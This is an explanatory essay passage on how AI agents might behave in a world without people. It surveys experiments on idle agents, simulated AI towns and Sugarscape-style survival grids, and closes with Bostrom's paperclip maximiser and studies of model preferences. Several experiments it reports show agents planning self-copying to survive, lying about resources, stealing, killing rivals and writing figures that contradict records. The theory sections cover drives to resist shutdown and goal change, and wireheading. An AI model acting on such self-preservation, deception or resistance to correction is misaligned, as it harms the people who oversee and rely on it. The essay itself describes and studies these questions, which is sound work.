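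Larger models can get stuck too. Kellogg, in *Does AI Get Bored?*, told a range of models that they had ten hours and nothing to do, and answered every message only with the time remaining. The hours were really a budget of text. DeepSeek V3 kept asking whether it could help with the countdown. Some models searched the web for things to do when bored, but only to suggest them to the user. Claude Opus 4.1, which had filled all ten of Szeider's cycles with philosophy, tended to start repeating itself quickly. GPT-5 did best, and in one conversation it invented a programming language, wrote a five-part story and practised memory exercises, following a plan it had made. This was an informal test, but it suggests that Szeider's results depended partly on his memory system and his instruction to explore.

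*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), the largest follow-up, gave ten models folders modelled on public offices, such as a hospital planning its ward coverage. The folders contained pending decisions and gaps to notice, and nothing in them changed unless the agent changed it. Under open instructions such as "Do what you want.", the agents read the records in 97 per cent of 1,800 runs. Yet in 80 per cent of the runs they wrote no file and were still going when they hit the limit on turns or time. In about a third, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, though it had no tool for asking anyone.

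When agents were explicitly asked to summarise the files, 86 per cent of runs produced something, although only half of the agents in those runs read the records first. So the idleness was mostly not caused by an inability to use the tools.

High output was not a sign of useful work either. Apertus-8B, a small open model, produced a file or set itself a task in 90 per cent of its open-ended runs, but it wrote only boilerplate in more than half of its runs. Most of the ten models were small or already old by 2026. When told to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, worked on at least one of the waiting problems in 87 per cent of runs, against about 3 per cent for the nine other models. In 35 per cent of its runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. Stronger models may therefore be less idle, but they may also write wrong figures that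 nobody would be there to notice.

### Twelve weeks with newer models

Short tests can't show whether an agent would settle into lasting work. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks, most of them on 2026 models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A timer woke each agent regularly. The agents had memories, internet access, and contact with one another and with people. An agent that used up its budget would stop running.

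The agents made many things that nobody had assigned. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, another wrote essays and a small game, and a third made animations out of text characters. But early on, they mostly reacted to messages. Masumori and colleagues removed the software's default instruction against pursuing self-preservation or acquiring resources, and told the agents that they were artificial life. Self-started activity then rose steeply, but other things changed around the same time, so the cause is uncertain.

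These agents did plan for their own survival. They devised a protocol in which the group would confirm that an agent's host machine had died before an encrypted copy could move elsewhere. Szeider's agents did nothing similar, but they had no budget that could run out, and nobody had described them as alive. An AI system's interest in surviving may depend a lot on what it was last told about survival.

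None of the agents earned enough to keep running after its starting money ran out, so the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays. The agents earned so little partly because the internet is full of sign-up checks designed to keep machines out. But Masumori and colleagues also found that a model that is good at solving problems it is given is markedly worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep running. This bears directly on survival after a plague, when AIs would have to notice a failing pump without anyone pointing it out.

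### What might carry over to a world without people

In Szeider's experiments, the human operator's replies sometimes changed what an agent did next. The operator answered an average of 8.3 messages per run from Sonnet and 7.7 from Opus. In one Opus run, the operator challenged a loose comparison with Gödel's theorems, and the agent turned to more scientific approaches. The operator later mentioned being mortal, and the agent devoted its closing reflections to how an ending can give things meaning. The o3 agents sent fewer than one message per run on average, so a project like the ant-colony algorithm might have turned out much the same without an operator.

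Most AI systems that outlived humanity would never have been told to do as they liked. They would still have their old jobs, some of which would stop making sense sooner than others. A customer-service system would have nobody left to answer, while one that inspects turbines every morning could carry on, at least until it needed a part. Kozachek and Srivastava's unchanging folders are a fair model of an abandoned office, and the difference between their results with open instructions and with an explicit task suggests that standing orders would shape the first years more than free choice would. A real abandoned office would also have alarms and failing equipment, which might prompt more action than a static folder does.

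The length of the runs is a harder limit. Twelve weeks is about a seventieth of the seventeen years it would take half of a stock of chips to fail at Titan's rate of loss. Nobody has watched an agent's memory fill up over a decade, so these studies can't show whether its projects would together produce anything lasting or whether its goals would drift. The repetition that Nachkov and colleagues saw might be fatal over a long period, or a better filing system might fix it.

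The models' topics, such as leap years, Gödel and Buddhist-sounding gratitude, come from text that people wrote. The first machines left without people would keep these habits, since a model's trained settings stay the same through a century of accurate copying unless something retrains it. The differences between models are therefore the finding most likely to carry over. A world left mostly with o3 might well fill with unfinished software, and one left mostly with Opus 4.1 with philosophy. But once the machines trained new models on their own output, for their own purposes, Szeider's eighteen runs would no longer be much of a guide.

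## Simulated towns populated only by AI agents

A successor civilisation would consist of many agents, but most of the idle agents in the earlier experiments worked alone or in pairs. A lone agent never has to decide who gets electricity when there isn't enough for everyone, or what to do about a neighbour who steals. Researchers can study these problems by having language models play characters in a simulated world where they can trade, make laws and die.

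Stanford's Smallville (2023), which pioneered this kind of experiment, covered at most a week of simulated time. The following year, the company Altera AI put much larger populations of agents into the building game Minecraft in Project Sid. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) reports that Project Sid's agents took up specialised jobs, managed resources together and spread cultural norms such as religion. But the project ran for only four hours and used models from a single company.

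Akkil and colleagues ran their own towns for fifteen days, using models from four companies. They work for Emergence AI, which builds autonomous agents for businesses, according to Verdict. The company concludes from the study that such agents need guardrails based on formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system will stay within set limits. It therefore has a commercial interest in dramatic results, though it has released its prompts and logs for others to check.

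### The rules

Emergence AI built five copies of one town, each with more than forty places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Each copy had ten agents with the same names and roles, such as scientist, explorer and conflict mediator. The copies differed only in the language models that powered the agents. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

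An agent died if its energy reached zero or if the others voted to remove it. Energy drained constantly, and to recharge, an agent had to go home and spend credits. Each agent started with three credits. It could earn more by presenting its recent work to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. It could also ask for gifts or steal. A law needed votes from 70 per cent of the agents. The proposer counted as a yes, so in a full town a law needed six other votes. Successful proposals could amend the constitution, add a tool, remove an agent or create a new one. A hidden AI administrator carried them out.

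The survival rules were thus the designers' inventions and had little in common with maintaining real chips and power stations. The designers also invited conflict. They banned violence, theft and arson and told every agent that violence was criminal, but they also told it that punching or intimidating others would restore its influence, one of its four needs. They told the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict". The crime figures therefore partly measure how each model handled contradictory instructions.

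### Which towns survived

The table shows one run per town. Its crime counts come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's blog post about the study, and cover successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Public posts | New constitutional articles | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 249 | 32 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 281 | 12 | 0 |
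| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 360 | 15 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Claude's town was peaceful but not especially honest. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' messages against the credit records and found 18 in which an agent that had credits claimed to have none and asked a neighbour for some. That was the most in any town, although the messages came from only a handful of episodes. The agents also agreed about nearly everything, and 98 per cent of their 332 votes on 58 proposals were in favour.

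The Grok agents were all dead within four days. Violence alone does not explain this, because the Gemini agents were just as violent and all survived. Both groups committed about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, with 183 crimes over four days for Grok and 683 over fifteen days for Gemini. Agents died only from lack of energy or by a vote, so punches could not kill them directly. Theft and arson could have starved some agents, since a fire closed a building to everyone for four hours, but Gemini's town had fires too.

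One Grok agent, Mira, told its neighbours that it was at zero energy and dying while it held about 15 credits, but it never recharged. Akkil and colleagues class this as fraud, though that would be strange if the agent didn't use the money to stay alive. The version of Grok they used does not reason step by step before it answers, which may have made the agent worse at looking after itself.

Emergence AI reports that the GPT-5-mini agents all died within seven days because they didn't take the actions needed to stay alive. The prompt showed each agent its energy level every turn and warned in capital letters that it would die at zero. Agents in the OpenLife experiment were poor at finding the problems they had to solve to keep running, whereas these agents were told about the problem and still didn't solve it. They also proposed laws but never voted on any. If they neglected the grant votes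 too, they would have lost their main source of credits.

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues list. (The paper and the blog post disagree about the total. The paper also gives two figures for Flora's arson attacks, 28 and 56.) Kade, which ran on Claude, committed three offences in 4,122 actions. It threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library. The Kade in the all-Claude town committed no crimes.

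Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift*, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. It could be one way that values drift in a successor civilisation. But Kade's values may have stayed the same, and it may just have met an arsonist for the first time. The Grok agents are better evidence that other agents influence behaviour. Crimes made up about 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed town, though this compares one run of each town, and the mixed town had only three Grok agents.

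The Mira agent in the mixed town eventually cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it called in its diary "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company, quoted in Verdict, described this as the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to terminate itself. But the vote only ended a character in a simulation, and the Gemini model behind it went on running other agents, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI system would choose to end its own existence.

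Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. The blog post's explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died, which is simpler than the suggestion by Akkil and colleagues that the agents may have developed some restraint.

Akkil and colleagues say their results do not support a ranking of models, although the headline of Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026) calls Claude "the safest". They ran each town several times and say the broad outcome was always the same, but they report numbers from only one representative run and don't say how many others there were. They also chose cheap models over each company's best, and the four were not evenly matched, since GPT-5-mini is a cut-down version of GPT-5 while Sonnet is not Anthropic's smallest model line. Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026) describes a second season that began on 29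 June, with models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral and with unexpected shocks to test the agents.

### What the towns produced

The study counted public writing, new laws and new tools, all of which could outlive the agents that made them, though it was not designed to measure lasting works. The mixed town published the most, with 360 posts (211 blog articles and 149 notices on the town billboard), even though it lost most of its population. The Claude agents mostly wrote longer pieces, and 193 of their 249 posts were blog articles.

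These numbers partly reflect the town's rules and incentives, so it's unclear how much the agents would have written without them. Publishing a good blog article restored an agent's influence, and the constitution required everyone to use the billboard. A hidden reviewer also rejected articles that were too short, lacked a picture or showed too little thought.

The designers also strongly influenced the laws. The constitution started with five articles, and Claude's town added 32, including a tax on inaction, accountability for wagers and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Flora, the town's resource strategist, proposed the tax on the first day. The designers had instructed Flora to push for taxes and told it that the economy should punish inaction. Kade's role was to make public bets, and the original constitution already required proof for any claim of discovery. The agents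 turned these hints into detailed law, which takes some skill, but they mostly developed purposes that people had given them. Akkil and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents obeyed the new articles.

The five towns together added only two tools, although agents could write code and propose new tools throughout the fifteen days and their instructions encouraged them to. Claude's town made a "phase transition scanner" and used it six times, and the mixed town made an auditing tool and used it three times. A civilisation that had to replace its own machinery would need to be much more inventive than these towns were, although fifteen days is not long.

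Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed town, produced the most interesting works. On the twelfth day, it published a statistical study of whether aggressive agents did more or less science, based on 2,110 recorded actions. It cited four earlier papers by agents in the town, including one by Kade, and gave probabilities for four predictions so that others could score them later. Lovely also laid 47 bricks for a five-column monument to the dead agents.

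Akkil and colleagues do not vouch for the study's numbers. Lovely's role was to be the town's memory and conscience, so it had a reason to build a memorial, but nobody had told it to build this one or to start a research programme with Kade. If a successor civilisation ever accumulated knowledge, it would presumably need a similar programme in which agents cite one another's work and make predictions that could turn out wrong, though four earlier papers are a very small start.

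### The member who never arrived

No town added an agent. In the chip equation, b was zero for every town, so populations could only hold steady or shrink. The two towns that lost no agents had none to replace, and neither made a proposal whose main purpose was to add one. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns died out without replacing any of the agents they lost.

Only the mixed town seriously tried to add new members. Its agents rejected or abandoned several early plans for recruits, then proposed a new member called Lux, the "Seventh Node". The town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors spent several days preparing by adopting a welcome protocol, passing an act to restore the town's historical records, and publishing a letter in which Kade and Lovely told Lux that its arrival would change everything.

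The letter gave a technical reason for this. In computing, a group of machines that must agree needs at least four members to tolerate one that is faulty or lying. The town had three agents, so Lux would have been the fourth. A fourth agent would also have made it easier to pass laws. If the 70 per cent rule counted only the living, three agents had to be unanimous, because two votes out of three is only 67 per cent. With four agents, three votes would have been enough.

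Lux never appeared on the list of residents, and Akkil and colleagues don't explain why the administrator's decision had no effect. They include an agent's claim about Lux among the falsehoods they verified, but an agent that had read the town hall's records might have honestly believed Lux existed. Creating an agent in this world took only a vote and a database change, and the attempt still failed. A civilisation that had to build a chip for each new member would have many more steps that could go wrong.

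### Sharing, breeding and killing on a grid

Agents reproduced readily in a simpler world where they didn't need anyone's permission. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models on a 30-by-30 grid based on a 1996 simulation called Sugarscape. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1, while a patch of food supplied 50. An agent could also give energy away, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. The agents were told that running out of energy meant death, but they were not told to survive or reproduce.

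In one test, Masumori and Ikegami gave GPT-4o-mini agents plentiful food and switched off sharing and attacking. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps. They tested only this model because the growing population was expensive to run. In a later test, they restored both actions and allowed breeding only while there were fewer than 60 agents. GPT-4o agents then shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents frequently tried to breed and rarely shared.

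To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The paper's summary reports attack rates of over 80 per cent in "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level, at 83.3 per cent. Two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in half of their trials. The other five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. Killing the other agent could postpone death by at most 20 steps. However, the agents could see only nearby squares, so they may have acted on the chance of finding food further away.

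The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported spread fits six trials per model. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials, and in only one of six when the instructions included an extra sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game. With so few trials, a difference at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect.

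Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, which they think models absorb from human writing. But a model that wrote whatever suited the scene might also behave differently once told the scene was a game. Under either explanation, some of the first machines left without people might kill when power ran short.

When told to fetch treasure from across a lethal patch of poison, agents running on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials, though it always obeyed when the path was safe. A machine population would need some members to risk destruction for tasks such as repairing a burning substation, but it would lose members for nothing if they kept walking into danger to carry out the orders of people who had died.

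### Acting on a false picture of the world

An agent can have sensible aims and still fail because it has lost track of its surroundings. Song and Cai (2026) tested this in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, using puzzles in which an agent had to move objects between rooms, get through locked doors or use software tools in the right order. The agent kept a written description of each puzzle's state, and at every step Song and Cai compared it with the true state recorded by a simulator.

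In the paper's tests, a small increase in difficulty could make a model's performance collapse suddenly. In the object-moving puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to keep track of and always failed with 20 or more. A finer search put the drop at about 14. The drop came at about 19 for GPT-4o-mini and about 10 for Llama-3 70B. The paper says that stronger models collapse later, but GPT-4o collapsed at about 16, earlier than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

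Song and Cai then asked whether the description or the actions failed first. They counted the description as failed once its average accuracy over several recent steps fell below one half, and the actions as failed at the first illegal move. In 71 to 78 per cent of the collapsed runs they analysed, depending on the puzzle and model, the description failed first, typically by two steps. In nearly all the others, both failed at the same step. By the first illegal move, the agent was relying on a description that was on average only 37 to 46 per cent accurate.

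Nobody has tested whether this happened in Emergence World, where an agent had to deal with more than forty places, nine neighbours and a growing body of law. It is a poor explanation for the GPT-5-mini deaths, because the platform told each agent its true energy level and credit balance every turn. It might explain mistakes about things the platform did not show as plainly. In the mixed town, for example, Flora announced that a law the town had rejected was in force, and the survivors prepared for a resident who did not exist.

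False beliefs don't always kill, either. Akkil and colleagues describe the Gemini agents as sharing elaborate stories with no basis in the town's records, and all ten survived. They could be wrong about a great deal and still survive because the platform tracked their energy accurately. After humanity, machines would have to track their own energy, using sensors that wear out, and a mistake about a cooling pump could do far more harm than a mistake about Lux.

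## A single AI with one fixed goal: the paperclip maximiser

The simulated towns were hard to predict partly because each had several agents with different roles. A world that a single system ran for a single purpose should be easier to reason about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contains the best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, and he picked paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal. In his scenario, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the system's goals. The system then turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

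### Any goal, similar means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out two claims behind the example. The *orthogonality thesis* is that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so a system could be brilliant at all three and use those skills only to count grains of sand.

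Bostrom argues that a system could be very intelligent and still pursue something as unimportant as paperclips. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan very well, perhaps by booking all his operations for Tuesdays. Even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system might plan well without being able to understand them. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect that the first machines to exist without people would pursue anything like paperclips.

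The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that most final goals favour the same instrumental goals. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already described "drives", tendencies that advanced systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk that year, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also take resources, copy itself onto other machines, and protect its goal, because a future version that didn't care about chess would play less of it.

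Bostrom lists five instrumental goals of this kind: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He attaches conditions to them. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular machine, so he thinks keeping its goal matters more than preserving its hardware. Greater intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a suitable rock. Systems with rivals may have reasons to change their final goals, such as convincing others that they will keep a bargain. A paperclip maximiser with the world to itself would have nobody to convince, though keeping its goal unchanged for millions of years might still be difficult.

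### What it would build

Like any other machines left without people, the maximiser would have to replace its chips, pumps and robots as they wore out. Even after solving that problem, it would probably spend the early decades building mines, power stations and more robots, and make almost no paperclips. Steelworks produced about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel in 2023, enough for about 2×10^15 one-gram clips. The Earth contains roughly 2×10^24 kilograms of iron, most of it in the core, and using it up at that rate would take a trillion years. If the maximiser put everything into building more industry and doubled its output every year, as Forethought thinks robot factories might, it would use up the iron in about forty years. Heat and other limits would interrupt the doubling long before then, but the calculation shows why the maximiser would expand industry first.

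Much of that industry would support research, since better materials and machines mean more clips. Bostrom thinks a singleton would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it shape the world, including self-replicating probes. Once one probe worked, making more would take almost no additional resources, so even a slight benefit would justify sending them out. Bostrom extends this to a system whose goal concerns only its home planet. It could use matter from elsewhere to build stronger defences and run computers that improve its planning. Because these would take fewer and fewer resources to build, it might never have a reason to stop adding to them. Even a system without rivals could need defences, since asteroids, alien civilisations and its own faulty copies could all reduce the number of clips.

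What the maximiser left behind would depend on the exact wording of its goal. If the goal is to *manufacture* as many paperclips as possible, it could keep melting down its clips and remaking them. It would need a modest stock of steel and all the energy it could get. It might never have many clips at once, and it would leave behind a furnace. If the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in existence at the same time, it would have to keep every clip and protect it from rust, so it would leave behind an enormous heap of paperclips.

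### Which human activities would return

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a future in which AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams settle the galaxy, argue about philosophy, split into political factions and build monuments to great robots of the past. He also imagines one in which a paperclip maximiser does none of this. He expects something in between, and points out that any goal would lead to some human activities. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to build better machines.

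The same reasoning applies to engineering, chemistry, geology and a good deal of mathematics, but only as far as they help a maximiser make paperclips. On the standard account that Bostrom describes, information that will never affect a decision has no instrumental value. A maximiser might therefore learn everything about the fatigue of steel wire without ever investigating why birds sang.

It is less clear whether the maximiser would keep records of human history. In Astral Codex Ten's story it erases them all because their atoms could become paperclips, but that seems premature. A hard disk weighs about 700 grams, so scrapping it yields at most 700 one-gram clips, while the Earth's iron would make about 2×10^27. If there were one chance in 10^20 that something on the disk would raise the final yield by 1 per cent, keeping it would add an expected 200,000 clips. Factory maintenance logs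 would easily be worth keeping on that basis. Diaries and poems might be too, if the maximiser thought it could ever meet another civilisation and wanted examples of how evolved minds behave. But it would treat them purely as data, and once it had no decisions left to make, it would turn the disks into clips.

Music and art look less likely to return. Alexander suggests that they may come mostly from drives to signal to others, and that music may be a by-product of other features of the human brain. A system without those drives might never develop music or art, and ruthless optimisation for a single goal might remove the drives from a system that had them. Play is harder to judge. Young animals seem to play partly for practice, and a maximiser would also have to try odd things to find better methods. However, it would drop each experiment as soon as it stopped being useful.

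Copies of the same maximiser would have little use for friendship. It helps people who cannot be sure of one another's aims, but the copies would share an aim and need only exchange information. The system might need many separate centres, because signals take time to travel long distances, but in Alexander's story every centre is just another paperclip maximiser.

### Two ways the building could stop

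A maximiser may keep working even after it has completed its goal. Bostrom considers a system that has to make only 32 paperclips. If it always chooses the action with the highest expected success, it will make the clips and then check that they all meet the specification. Suppose it begins with a 1 per cent doubt that they do, and each check halves that doubt. After ten checks the doubt is about one in 100,000, still more than zero. If further checking uses up nothing the system values and it has nothing better to do, it will go on checking, and may acquire more and more resources to check with.

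Designers could prevent this by penalising every check slightly, or by having the system count 99.9 per cent confidence as success. A system with the second rule could stop once it had made the 32 paperclips. It would then have no reason to repair anything, and its machines would slowly break down.

The system could also stop building because it tampered with its own measure of success. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after rats that had wires in their pleasure centres and pressed a button for stimulation instead of eating. In Omohundro's version, the chess robot has a register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to maximise that number, it can increase the number without playing chess, but changing the register achieves nothing if its goal is to win games in the outside world. Tomasik (2014) similarly suggests that smart agents may avoid wireheading because they would see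 that it defeats their current goals, though he calls the argument speculative.

Tampering would end paperclip production, but what happened to the rest of the civilisation would depend on how well the system understood itself. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* notes that an agent built only to maximise reward may not model itself, in which case it cannot protect or improve its hardware. Such an agent might set its number very high and then do nothing else until the power failed. But a system that knew the register was part of a machine, and whose goal was to keep the number high for as long as possible, would have a reason to guard that machine. It would still need power stations, repair robots and defences, and perhaps probes to bring spare material.

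### Whether organic life would survive

A plague that killed only humans would leave forests and oceans to recover. A paperclip maximiser would compete with other species for land, sunlight and atoms, and even without any hostility towards them, it would have no reason to spare them.

A paperclip maximiser could kill most living things just by running its factories, because nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. People use about 2×10^13 watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2×10^17 watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Energy use would match that after fewer than thirteen doublings, which would take about 440 years at 2 per cent growth a year, or less than thirteen years if it doubled every year.

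The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of temperature. If industry adds heat equal to a fraction x of the absorbed sunlight, the average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvin or 15°C, becomes roughly

T = 288 × (1 + x)^(1/4)

| Doublings of industry | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Average warming |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.4°C |
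| 8 | 4% | 3°C |
| 10 | 17% | 12°C |
| 12 | 68% | 40°C |
| 13 | 137% | 69°C |

These figures assume that the atmosphere traps heat as well as it does today. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the real warming would be greater. Ten doublings would probably kill most large animals, and thirteen would leave little alive except microbes that thrive in heat.

The calculation applies to energy newly released on Earth, for example by nuclear reactors, or beamed down from space. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so a solar-powered maximiser would add much less heat, though its panels would block light from plants. Chips also work badly when hot, which would give the maximiser a reason to move its industry into space. But chips might tolerate much more warming than forests can, so the move might come too late for the forests.

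It also could not quickly take the planet apart for its iron. Overcoming gravity to remove all of the Earth's matter takes at least 2×10^32 joules. All the sunlight the Earth absorbs would take more than 50 million years to supply that much energy, but the Sun's entire output would supply it in about a week. At first, the main dangers to life on the surface would therefore be heat and loss of light. Microbes deep in the rock might survive until the maximiser had built enough solar collectors in space to take the rock apart.

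A system with even a slight preference for keeping nature could leave the Earth alone, because one planet is a tiny part of what it could eventually reach. A pure maximiser would use the Earth too, however little that added to its total.

### Objections to instrumental convergence

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. Stopping someone from unplugging the computer isn't a chess move, so the program could never consider it. This is a good reason not to worry about ordinary chess programs, but a system that ran power stations and chip factories after humanity would already have to plan how to keep machines powered.

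The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the more general objection that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he would rather spend the time on other things. A superintelligence whose only goal was to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to gather resources or improve its mind.

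Gallow then asks what a superintelligence called Sia would do if her desires were random. He gives every way the world could turn out a random score, D(W), for how much Sia would like it. Her expected score for an action A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability of outcome W if she does A. Between any two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. If one keeps Sia running and the other shuts her down, the odds are even.

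With three or more actions, Sia is biased towards those that leave less to chance. If an action is certain to lead to one outcome, its expected score varies as much as the scores themselves. If it could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, good and bad scores partly cancel out, and the expected score varies only half as much. The certain action is therefore more likely to have the highest expected score, and also more likely to have the lowest. In one example with three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping the same desires and one towards having more choices later. He finds none towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources. Seeking power tends to provide more choices but leaves more to chance, and in a reply to readers Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger.

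This does little to weaken the paperclip example. If Sia's scores are random, how much she would like a world with a billion paperclips is unrelated to how much she would like one with a billion and one. But a maximiser's scores rise with every clip, so almost anything that lets it make more is worth doing. Gallow undermines the broader idea that even a system with completely unknown goals will probably behave in the same way.

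In a world without people, selection would also favour machines that pursue survival and some resources. Machines that did nothing to maintain themselves would stop working within decades as their chips failed. Most of those still running after a century would have pursued these goals, even if few machines did at the start. But this selects only for enough industry to keep the machines running, which is much less than turning the planet into factories.

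Other philosophers dispute different steps. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* claims that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds problems with existing accounts. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, a paperclip maximiser could give up its goal without making a mistake in its reasoning. Gallow's result suggests it would still lean towards keeping that goal.

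### What today's models seem to prefer

Language models don't obviously have one overriding goal, but *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether their preferences are as consistent as a maximiser's would be. The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each description a score, with some random variation, and checked how well the scores predicted other choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three descriptions formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When those models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-scoring option over 60 per cent of the time.

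Larger models also tended to have preferences against gaining power by force and against having their values changed. The convergence thesis would predict the second result, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

Later studies disagree about how orderly these preferences are. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirms that a single ranking can predict about 94 per cent of a model's held-out choices, but also reports a gap between the rankings and how models behave. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that the more capable of its 20 models had fewer cycles. Excluding models that strongly favoured an option because of its position in the question weakened this trend on one set of tasks, and on the other it was no longer statistically significant.

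Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tried a harder test. They took 100 statements and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, with every step up adding more of whatever made the statement attractive. They compared all seven versions with the same 30 other statements. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose a statement as the statement gets better. GPT-5.4 met this standard in only 41.3 per cent of cases, or 58.6 per cent when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini reached 74.3 per cent with reasoning, so greater size didn't make the model more coherent. The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as failure, but a paperclip maximiser choosing between numbers of paperclips would never fail it.

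One explanation is that a model contains several rankings and uses different ones at different times. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Across seven open models and four tasks, mixtures of rankings often predicted choices better than a single ranking. For these moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 in Gemma 4 31B to nearly 5 in DeepSeek-R1 14B.

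These rankings may partly reflect inconsistent guessing rather than competing values. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings even when the task was to say which of two American cities had more people, which has only one right order. Preferences may also depend on where a model is working, as *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports, and no present-day deployment closely resembles a world without people.

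Even perfectly coherent preferences wouldn't make a system a paperclip maximiser, because it could coherently want many different things. Mazeika and colleagues found that the value models put on N units of something often fits the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where a and b are constants for each kind of thing. On this curve, going from one unit to two adds as much value as going from a million to two million. If a system had such a curve for several things that cost the same, and simply added the values together, it would do best to divide its resources in proportion to the a of each. With an a of 9 for paperclips and 1 for gardens, it would spend a tenth of everything it had on gardens. Nobody has shown that models add values together in this way, or that they would act on them with a planet at their disposal. But a successor with preferences of this shape would still have reasons to expand,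 and it would build a much more varied world than Bostrom's.

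## A civilisation that keeps its founding goals for millions of years

A maximiser would have reason to keep its final goal, but it would need a way to do so while its machines wore out and its knowledge grew. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that this would probably be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think somebody could use AGI to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

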